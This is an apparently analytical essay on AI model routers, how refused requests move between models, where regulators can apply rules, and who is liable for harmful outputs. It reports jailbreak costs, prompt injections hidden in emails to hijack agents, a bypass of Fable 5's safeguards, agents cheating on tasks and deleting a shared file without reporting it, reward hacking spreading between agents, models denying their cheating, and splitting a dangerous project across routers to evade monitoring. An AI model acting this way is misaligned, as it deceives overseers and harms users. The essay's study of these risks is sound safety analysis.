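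In July 2026, the research group FAR.AI tested how much an attacker would have to spend to get four frontier models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, but breaking those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. For any attack that Grok or Gemini could help with, the other developers' safeguards did little to stop someone with $300. FAR.AI also proposed a minimum standard consisting only of defenses that some developers already use.

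### Abilities that only the frontier has

Few refused requests move to another model when no other model can do what the person wants. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks in July. Their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks, but that it was much less capable than the best American models.

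One test used 41 real vulnerabilities in part of the Chrome browser. With their outer layer of safeguards turned off, the best American models gained the ability to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome, on an average of 20 of the 41, while Kimi K3 did so on none. Given this result, Kimi K3's true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, but that would be only about a seventh of the American models' rate. Someone who needs this kind of exploit and can't get it from a frontier model would gain little by switching to Kimi K3.

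The second test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed it in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. The difference matters less to a patient attacker, who can keep retrying because nobody can suspend the account of someone who runs an open-weight model privately. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 65%, about the same as for a single attempt with one of the best closed models. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and real ones might notice the failed attempts.

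Low displacement doesn't last. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as good at cyberattacks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. GLM-5.2 also never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks. Anthropic's safeguards on Opus 4.6 probably prevented much less misuse once GLM-5.2 was available.

A safeguard's value therefore lasts about as long as the developer's lead, which is between three and seven months on most measures. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 harmful requests a month, and 10% of them are fulfilled elsewhere until an open-weight model catches up after six months, then 90% after that. The safeguard stops 5,400 requests from being fulfilled in the first six months and 600 in the next six. The early months can still have a lasting effect if software companies use them to fix the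 flaws that attackers would have exploited, but it is harder to prepare for a biological attack in that time.

### Models with similar abilities can differ in safety

Routers usually compare models on quality and cost, but models that are similar on both can behave very differently. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents on ordinary tasks.

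*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, in which each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it.

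| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The news site InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst for fraud by AI agents, but that two closed models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse still. Staying with one developer isn't enough to avoid the problem either, since Google's models ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. A developer's own router could therefore also switch a customer to a model more prone to fraud.

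Suppose a company tests its agent on GPT-6.2 Astra, then turns on a router that sends a fifth of its tasks to Gemini 3.8 Flash. If its tasks resemble Gray Swan's, the agent will cheat on about 13% of them, 16 times as often as before.

Mixing models could be worse than this average suggests. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and found that agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate cheat. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected". Vaid didn't test routers, but a careful model that takes over a half-finished task from a careless one could be in a similar position.

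Routers may also learn to pick models that cheat. A router that scores models by whether their code passes an automatic test will count a successful cheat as a success, and a cascade that relies on the same test won't send the task to a better model.

Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them, which also makes the results harder for outsiders to check. A low score on its tasks doesn't guarantee good behavior elsewhere. Constantin reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five frontier models in a UK AISI test cheated on cyber tasks, and most would not admit it. Newer models aren't always safer. AISI found in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that an earlier version of Astra attacked targets without permission more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. The simulation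 ran with the cyberattack filters turned off, so it measured what the model would attempt, not what customers would see.

CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 were mixed too. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious questions about cyberattacks, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models, but less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar events and documents to see whether they would hijack an agent. Publicly known attacks never succeeded against GLM-5.2, but attacks tailored to the model worked better on it than on the closed American models.

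CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, so the results might differ on Z.ai's service or another host's. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. The results also show only how much misuse is possible through prompts, not what someone could do after removing the model's refusals.

Much of a closed model's safety comes from separate filters that developers run on its inputs and outputs, rather than from its weights. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that an early version of Astra rarely refused requests to help evade safety screening when these filters were off. Versions with the full safeguards always refused. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request even without the filters.

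An open-weight model comes without its developer's outer filters, so each host has to decide whether to add its own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The index tests closed models through their developers' services and open-weight models without outer filters, as a motivated attacker would use them. A customer who uses an open-weight model through a careful host may therefore get better protection than the model's score suggests. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, so it leaves out bias and manipulation.

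Safety scores can also go out of date. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) repeatedly tested models on the same biology questions, and in early November the share of harmless questions that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%. Before that, the model was refusing most people who had a legitimate reason to ask. Some of them may have switched to models with weaker safeguards and used those models for their other requests too.

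### What a developer can't see behind an intermediary

A developer may not know who its users are when they come through an aggregator. On Gray Swan's test, one attempt to get past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against biological misuse succeeds 2.9% of the time. If attempts are independent, someone who makes 20 has a 44% chance of success. A developer that blocks people after five attempts cuts that chance to 14%. But if the same person can return under three more identities, with five attempts under each, the chance is 44% again.

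Developers therefore ask the companies between them and the user to do some of this work. OpenAI, for example, relies on application companies to label each user with a code and keep blocked people out.

The main penalty for failing to check users is losing access to the model. That gives a small application company a strong reason to check, because it could lose its whole business over one bad customer. The threat is less convincing against a large reseller, since the developer would also lose a lot of revenue and cut off thousands of honest users.

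A developer also sees less of the pattern when requests are spread across several companies. Suppose someone splits a dangerous project into ten harmless-looking questions, and each developer's software raises an alarm if it receives at least five of them. Sending all ten to one developer would set off the alarm. But if a router spreads them at random over four developers' models, each developer has only about an 8% chance of receiving five or more, and there is a 69% chance that none does.

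A router would probably send the harder questions to a frontier model. These may be the most revealing ones, but that model's developer can't see the rest of the task or what the user does with the answer. An open-weight model might have handled all the earlier steps, including the one that would have made the user's purpose obvious.

The router is better placed to see the whole project, but OpenRouter doesn't keep requests by default, so it can't look for patterns across days. Some routers can't read requests at all. Joseph Perla told Axios that TrustedRouter is encrypted end to end to keep computing "confidential".

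Encryption affects safeguards differently for closed and open-weight models. Whoever sells a closed model has to decrypt each request somewhere to answer it, so the developer's filters can still check the content, though the developer may not learn who sent it. A host that runs an open-weight model in a sealed environment, as Tinfoil does, can choose whether to put a filter inside that environment. Most people who want this privacy have ordinary reasons, such as protecting company secrets.

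### Copying through resold access

The same blind spots make it harder to notice when a competitor is copying a model through distillation. The accounts that Anthropic complained about in February averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each. A busy programmer's account could easily look similar, so the copying becomes visible only when someone connects the accounts.

Developers have complained that competitors also copied their models through resold access. A reseller mixes many customers' requests together, so a developer that sees only the combined traffic would have trouble identifying a customer who was copying its model. Stricter identity checks would help, but honest resellers would have to pay for them, and competitors could move to less careful resellers.

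It isn't clear how much copying happens this way. A joint report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of Chinese developers' apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models", but that finding covers copying by any route. The report also found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used in the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

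Copying a model also makes displacement worse. It helps competitors catch up sooner, which shortens the period when a safeguard works best, and the copy lacks the original developer's outer filters.

### One safety policy for every model

Routers could also improve safety. A router that checks every request can apply the same policy to hundreds of models, including those with no safeguards of their own. It can also recognize a customer who keeps switching models after refusals, which no single developer can do.

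Some indirect evidence suggests that controls outside the model work. Dang's *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show* describes an experiment in which researchers at the company Cogent told five frontier models to cheat. A fixed policy that checked each tool call cut successful cheating by about 79%. If a router's policy worked as well on the mixture of Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash above, cheating would fall from 13% of tasks to just under 3%, still more than three times Astra's rate alone. But Cogent tested a limited set of actions that its policy could block, and a router that only passes text may have no access to what an agent does with its tools.

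A single policy for everyone would also produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million requests are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of those but flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It would stop 95 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. A router could reduce the problem by letting security firms and biology labs prove who they are, but then it would have to run the identity checks that many customers use intermediaries to avoid.

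People can also get around a router's policy by using another router, going directly to a host or running an open-weight model at home. Since the host Fireworks alone handles several times as many tokens as OpenRouter, even a perfect filter at OpenRouter would miss most of the open-weight traffic. A router's policy would be most useful against people who aren't determined enough to go elsewhere.

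OpenRouter scans for child sexual abuse material and blocks some objectionable input, but it currently requires fairly little else. Routers mostly let customers set their own limits. According to Axios, companies can choose which models and providers they trust with their data. A company worried about cheating could use the same kind of control to exclude Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Router companies have a commercial reason to do more about cheating, because customers would pay for a router that took its cost into account. The router could subtract the expected cost of bad behavior from each model's score, just as it already subtracts the price. If a cheap model saves 13 cents per task but cheats 62 percentage points more often, the extra cheating cancels the saving once each cheat costs more than about 21 cents to find and fix.

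Customers have little reason to pay for a router that refuses to help them harm other people. Someone who wants help with an attack can use a router's settings to choose the models least likely to refuse, so the router would have to impose a policy of refusing such requests, either voluntarily or because the law required it.

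## Where regulators can apply rules that hold

A law requiring routers to refuse dangerous requests would be easy to evade. Rules work better at a chokepoint, a layer of the supply chain that has few companies and is hard to bypass. Those companies also need to know the facts the rule depends on and be within the regulator's jurisdiction.

### Four tests for each layer

| Layer | Few companies? | Hard to get round? | Knows the relevant facts? | Within reach of the law? |
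|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers | Yes. Nvidia has about three-quarters of the market for running models | Mostly. New chips are hard to replace, but old ones keep working | No. They know who buys chips, not what the chips run | Mostly. US export law follows American chips abroad |
| Clouds | Partly. A few giants and many smaller firms | Partly. Customers can buy machines or rent abroad | Partly. They know who rents and how much, but usually not why | Mostly. The largest are American |
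| Developers of closed models | Yes. Only a handful are at the frontier | Partly. Nobody else can supply the model, but similar ones follow within months | Mostly. They test the model and often see requests, but may not know the user | Yes, for the American ones |
| Developers of open-weight models | Yes, near the frontier | No, once the weights are public | Partly. They know how they trained the model, not who uses it | Partly. Many of the leading ones are Chinese |
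| Hosts | No. OpenRouter listed 90 by the end of 2025 | No. Customers can switch hosts or run a copy | Mostly. They see requests, except in sealed environments | Partly. Many countries have hosts |
| Routers | Partly. OpenRouter is the largest marketplace, but anyone can run a router | No. Customers can go directly to hosts | Partly. They see requests to many models, but may keep no records | Partly. The law can reach a marketplace more easily than free software |
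| Applications | No | No | Yes. They usually know the customer and see the whole exchange | Partly. Small foreign ones are hard to pursue |

The companies that know most about a harmful request are the easiest to avoid, while Nvidia, which is very hard to avoid, does not know what anyone asks a model. Developers of closed models come closest to passing all four tests, and most current AI law on dangerous models applies to developers.

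### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. From August 2, 2026, the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

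Every provider must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes the model poses "systemic risk", and the provider must also test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

The threshold can miss cheap but capable models. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek reports that its V3 model activates 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a third of the threshold, yet V3 was the base for R1, which shook stock markets in January 2025. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but it must justify each designation.

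A provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from documenting it and informing the companies that build on it. The provider still needs the copyright policy and the training summary, and it loses the exemption if the model poses systemic risk. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a license that restricts use by large companies doesn't qualify. Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash in August under the permissive MIT license, according to Tunguz, and two days later released its flagship under the license that makes large hosts pass a security review. Probably only the smaller model could qualify for the exemption. A developer that keeps some control over hosts may therefore have more legal duties than one that gives up all control.

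Under the guidelines' rule of thumb, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if its changes use more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and its duties then cover only the changes. Bridgewater's fine-tuning of Qwen almost certainly used far less than that. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests also takes far less, so someone could remove a model's safeguards without becoming its provider.

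The Act has no category for routers. OpenRouter isn't obviously a "provider", because it sells DeepSeek's models under DeepSeek's name. A "distributor" makes an AI system available, but OpenRouter mostly gives access to models, which the Act treats as components of systems. Even if OpenRouter counted as a distributor, its duties in that role would cover only high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. A "deployer" uses an AI system under its own authority, which describes OpenRouter's business customers better than OpenRouter itself.

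A router company takes on more duties as it builds more of the product. If it offers a chatbot under its own name, it is that chatbot's provider and has to make sure users know they are talking to a machine. Software that predicts which model will answer best may also be an AI system, though rarely a high-risk one. If a developer has clearly excluded the EU from its license and an application company still sells a product built on the model in the EU, then under the guidelines the company counts as the model's provider and takes on the developer's duties.

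### State laws and federal bills

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. They must publish a report when they release such a model. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is close to California's law after amendments. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. Illinois has also passed a law on frontier models, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

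Neither California nor New York requires anything of a company that only hosts or routes other companies' models. Their penalties are also small for the companies they do cover. California can fine a developer at most $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

Congress could override parts of these laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold and adds company-size tests. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It would have to publish a safety framework, comply with it and pay for an independent audit every year. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also need assessments by government-licensed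 organizations.

The bill lets the official in charge raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, some of those models would fall outside the law, and only Congress could extend it to cover them.

The bill's treatment of substitutes also matters for routing. A developer normally isn't responsible for information that people can find elsewhere in a similar form, but the bill counts only sources "other than a foundation model", so a developer couldn't excuse a dangerous answer by showing that DeepSeek's model gives the same one. For weapons, however, the bill covers only assistance "that is not publicly available". Courts might have to decide whether a model's help is publicly available when anyone can download the model for free.

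The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a cosponsor, says the bill would override state rules only on the catastrophic risks it covers, leaving states free to legislate on matters such as privacy and child safety. That would still probably displace much of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The House sent the bill to two committees on July 23, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action by early September. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Senate negotiators have their own draft, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

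### The June order against Anthropic

The government had already blocked two models without any of these laws. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Amazon researchers then bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The Commerce Department responded with the June 12 order to keep both models from foreign nationals.

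A single letter was enough to shut off both models on every host, but it also cut off people it wasn't aimed at. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so Americans lost access too. Most application companies couldn't have verified it either, since an email address and a payment card don't establish nationality. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls for checking nationality.

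The order also left similar abilities available elsewhere. Anthropic tested eight other models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and found that all of them could produce the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, displacement for this task was close to 100%, and a customer with a router could have switched immediately. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but dozens of security executives also signed a letter calling the ability a normal feature of models that write secure code (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*). The government may have been more worried about what else the bypass could unlock. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

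The legal basis was also shaky. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license to export something. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says Commerce regularly sends such letters to chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but an order covering every foreigner was unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely isn't an export if the customer receives no technology or source code. A bill to give Commerce power over remote access was still pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

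On June 26, Commerce allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and it lifted the controls on both models four days later. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Fable routes blocked requests to the weaker Opus 4.8, so Anthropic is using a router as a safeguard. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to major new models and their safeguards.

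That access could prove more useful to regulators than the shutdown, because a regulator that tests models itself depends less on tips from companies with something to gain. In June, regulators were reacting to a report from Amazon, which hosts Anthropic's models, owns part of the company and competes with it. Roytburg quotes analysts who suspect that this rivalry played some part, though other reports suggest Amazon went to Anthropic first.

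Using a chokepoint can also weaken it. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Roytburg that foreign customers might turn to models from their own countries. A business in Canada that lost Fable overnight has good reason to set up a router with an open-weight backup, which would make the next order less disruptive and less effective.

### The November chip rule

The Commerce Department's November rule applies to chips instead of models. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around limits on chip shipments by using data centers in third countries (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

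Under the rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster describes it, a seller needs a license if it knows that its advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed that also reflects the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same processing performance as H100s, so its cluster would be 2.7 times the limit.

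A company can't avoid the rule by splitting its computing among several small sites, because data centers that work together as one system count as one. The rule also applies when a data center switches existing chips to Chinese customers, even if the chips' current owner didn't import them. Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

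This approach avoids the main legal weakness of the June order. Commerce regulates the chips, which export law clearly covers, and makes the license depend on how the data center will use them, so it doesn't have to argue that renting out computing is an export. Some legal disputes remain, though. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier data center deals "contestable".

Chip sellers still depend on what data center operators tell them, and the operators depend on what customers tell them, so a Chinese developer could try to rent through a reseller that hides who owns it. The rule also doesn't restrict what a model may do, so it can slow down a Chinese developer that wants to build a safe model as much as one that wants to build a dangerous one.

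Running a model that is already public also takes far fewer chips than the rule covers. If DeepSeek V4 Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters are stored in four bits each, the model is about 800 gigabytes and fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Such a server has about 1% of the processing performance that triggers the rule, so the rule mostly affects models that don't exist yet. The rule also formally removed the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had declined to enforce.

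### Companies, clouds or marketplaces

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the largest AI developers as companies instead of regulating individual models. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), they suggest basing the rules on something like a company's spending on AI research and development. They argue that the amount of computing used to train a model is becoming a poor guide to risk, and that some dangers come from what a developer does internally before it releases anything. The FRONTIER Act borrows part of this idea by combining a computing threshold with tests of revenue and spending. Representative Scott Franklin, one of its sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

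This proposal spares start-ups and firms like Bridgewater that adapt existing models for their own use. It works less well if small companies can cheaply copy what large ones have built. A developer that spends $200 million and catches up through distillation could release a dangerous model while staying below the spending threshold.

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues propose four roles for cloud providers: securing models, keeping records of customers, verifying how customers use large amounts of computing, and helping to enforce the rules. A provider can usually tell how many chips a customer rents, and for how long, without reading the customer's data, so it is well placed to notice a large training run but not a single dangerous question. The Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American providers verify their foreign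 customers' identities. The November rule gives data centers a reason to make similar checks, since they can't show that they are below the limit without knowing who owns their customers.

In *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2024), Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, where people find models, deal with harmful ones. They argue that regulators could work through such platforms if the platforms moderate carefully, fairly and proportionately, but that their current methods are limited. A model is harder to judge than a video because the same file can have both harmless and harmful uses. Regulators could extend this approach to companies that run models, for example by requiring them to filter requests for help with weapons.

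If such a duty applied only to hosts, routers would send more traffic to hosts that escape it. Suppose compliance raises one host's price from $2.00 to $2.20 while an otherwise identical foreign host still charges $2.00. OpenRouter's default rule makes a host's chance of getting a request inversely proportional to the square of its price, so the foreign host would get 21% more requests than the one that complied. Requiring marketplaces to list only hosts with adequate filters would remove that advantage, at least for customers who stay on the marketplace.

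| Proposal | If someone has already downloaded the model | If a foreign company hosts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for the largest developers | No effect on existing copies. The developer could still have to assess its next release before publishing the weights | Regulators may struggle to collect a fine from a foreign developer with no business in their country |
| Customer checks by clouds | Clouds could notice someone renting many chips to run or retrain it, but not someone using a private server | The checks would cover American clouds' foreign sites, but other clouds only if the US made checks a condition of buying chips |
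| Duties on hosts and marketplaces | They would cover people who use the model through a regulated company, but not those who run it privately | Marketplaces could drop the host, but customers could still go to it directly |

None of the three can recall a model, so the last good opportunity to prevent misuse of an open-weight model comes before its release. The FRONTIER Act partly reflects this by listing the release of weights among the changes that can require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. For developers outside the law's reach, regulators can at most raise the cost of large-scale use. That could still protect against a company offering millions of people a model with no safeguards, but it wouldn't stop a small group with one server.

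### Payment companies as gatekeepers

Foreign hosts still need a way to get paid, which gives payment companies some power over them. Stripe, one such company, announced on November 10 that it had completed its purchase of OpenRouter, the largest router, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、AIモデル選択基盤「OpenRouter」の買収を完了、収益とコスト最適化を支援* (2026).

Payment companies can be very effective gatekeepers. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Kirill Levchenko and colleagues traced the businesses behind spam email by buying some of the goods it advertised. A few banks processed the payments for 95% of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software advertised in the spam the researchers studied. The sellers could easily replace a blocked website, but finding another bank was much harder. In December 2020, Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments on Pornhub after The New York Times reported on videos of child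 abuse there. Within days, the site removed most of its videos because unverified users had uploaded them.

But payment companies have also blocked things that were legal. In 2010, Visa, Mastercard and PayPal cut off donations to WikiLeaks amid pressure from American politicians, without a court order. In July 2025, the game store Itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including many that broke no law, after a campaign aimed at payment companies. Stripe was one of the payment companies Itch.io had to satisfy.

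This power depends on someone making a payment, so payment companies can't block a free download or a model on a private server. A host in China can use Chinese payment services instead. Payment companies could put more pressure on a foreign host that sells an unfiltered model to Western customers by card.

Owning OpenRouter could also give Stripe unusually good information. Stripe already has to verify the businesses whose payments it handles, and OpenRouter knows which models its customers use. If Stripe combined these records, it could offer less restricted models to verified security firms and biology labs while refusing customers it couldn't identify. But combining them would give one company a detailed picture of what many businesses do with AI. Dropping models that lack safeguards would also be hard to reconcile with OpenRouter's promise to treat models equally.

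Stripe would also have a commercial reason to refuse doubtful customers without investigating them. At a 5.5% fee, a customer who buys $100 of credit brings in $5.50, which wouldn't pay for much of an expert's time to check whether a suspicious question was legitimate research.

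## Who is responsible for a harmful output

If an output hurts someone, a court may have to decide which company pays, and a single routed answer can involve five companies.

Suppose a firm in Germany sells an assistant that answers household questions, and a user asks how to clear a blocked drain. The firm's software calls a router, which picks an open-weight model that a third party has modified to refuse fewer questions. An independent host runs the model, so the company that originally trained it never learns of the question. The user follows the model's answer, which is to pour in bleach and then an acidic descaler. The mixture gives off chlorine gas, which damages his lungs and costs him €200,000 in treatment and lost earnings.

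### The EU's new liability law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, which applies from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product, even if people only use it through the cloud. A manufacturer must compensate anyone its defective product injures, even if it was careful. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them.

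The user's first problem is that information is not a product under the Directive, so the publisher of an e-book isn't liable under it for bad advice. The EU's top court took the same view of the old law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The court ruled that a reader who followed this advice could not claim that the newspaper was a defective product.

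The user could reply that he is suing over software that generated dangerous advice, not over a text that someone wrote. The Directive's preamble supports him, since it would hold manufacturers liable for harm from products they designed to be able to behave unexpectedly. His argument seems stronger, because otherwise a chatbot could hardly ever count as defective. But Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects that courts will have to work out when software errors lead to compensation.

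If the user gets past that problem, each company is in a different position.

| Company | Why it might be liable | Its best defense |
|---|---|---|
| Firm | It sells the assistant under its own name and answers for the components it chose to include | It has few, since being careful is not a defense |
| Router | Its service may be a defective component of the assistant | The firm's own instructions caused the problem |
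| Host | Its service may also be a defective component | It ran the model exactly as published |
| Modifier | It counts as a manufacturer if it changed the model substantially and then supplied it commercially | It shared the model for free, outside any business |
| Original developer | It made the model that the others built on | The flaw didn't exist when it released the model |

The firm is the easiest party to sue. A warning in its app that answers may be wrong would not alone make a defective assistant safe.

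The router and the host are harder cases. Both could count as components, because a component can be a digital service that the product needs in order to work, and the assistant can't answer anything without them. But the user would have to show that the router's or host's own service was defective. Showing that a better model, Claude Fable, would have warned him about the gas wouldn't be enough.

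A court might instead treat the router as a distributor. A distributor is liable only if no responsible company in the EU can be identified and the distributor doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Denmark plans to be stricter and make distributors prove that they didn't make the product dangerous.

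The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a modified model on Hugging Face is probably exempt, and the firm that builds it into a product is then liable for its flaws. But charging nothing doesn't guarantee the exemption. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026) suspects that a free tool on a company's website would still be commercial. A developer such as DeepSeek, which publishes its weights but also sells access to its models, could face the same argument. The exemption is also written for software whose source code is openly shared, and it isn't clear that published weights qualify.

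A manufacturer remains responsible for defects that arise after release as long as it can still update the product. The developer of an open-weight model can't update copies people have downloaded, so releasing the weights gives it a better defense against liability for later defects.

The new rules cover only products that reach the EU market on or after December 9. Models already on sale stay under the old law, and lawyers disputed whether that law treated software as a product. An older assistant can come under the new rules if its maker substantially modifies it. Switching to a different model might count as a substantial modification if it creates a risk the firm didn't foresee in its original risk assessment.

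The user's rights also depend on where he lives, because each country must write the Directive into its own law. Reed Smith found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany's parliament passed its law on October 8, but Januschewsky found no government bill before Austria's parliament on December 4. A user in Vienna might therefore have to rely on the old Austrian law, since a directive doesn't by itself create duties between private parties.

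Countries can also differ on whether a manufacturer escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. Germany generally allows this defense, but Finland does not. The defense could matter for AI models because developers can't predict everything their models will do, though some dangers, such as mixing bleach and acid, are already well known.

The Directive doesn't cover purely financial losses. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts this with JPMorgan's practice of leaving customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. If an agent buys 1,500 shares instead of 150, the customer has to rely on contract law or show that someone was at fault. The European Commission proposed separate AI liability rules in 2022 but withdrew them in 2025. In *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that Socialist and Green lawmakers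 want such rules back, while the center-right says the AI Act is enough.

### Negligence, products and Section 230 in the United States

An American user would probably sue under state law for negligence, product liability or both. To prove negligence, the user must show that a company owed them a duty of reasonable care and caused their injury by failing to meet it. Under a test Judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947, a company is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. Suppose a filter for dangerous chemical mixtures costs $3,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $200,000 injury from 5% to 1%. The filter would prevent $8,000 of expected harm a year, so a company that skipped it would be negligent under Hand's test.

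Product liability usually doesn't require proof of carelessness, but in many states a plaintiff who blames a product's design must show that a reasonable alternative was available. Routers make this easier to prove because the user's expert could send the same question to hundreds of other models and record which ones warned about the gas, how much they cost and how quickly they answered.

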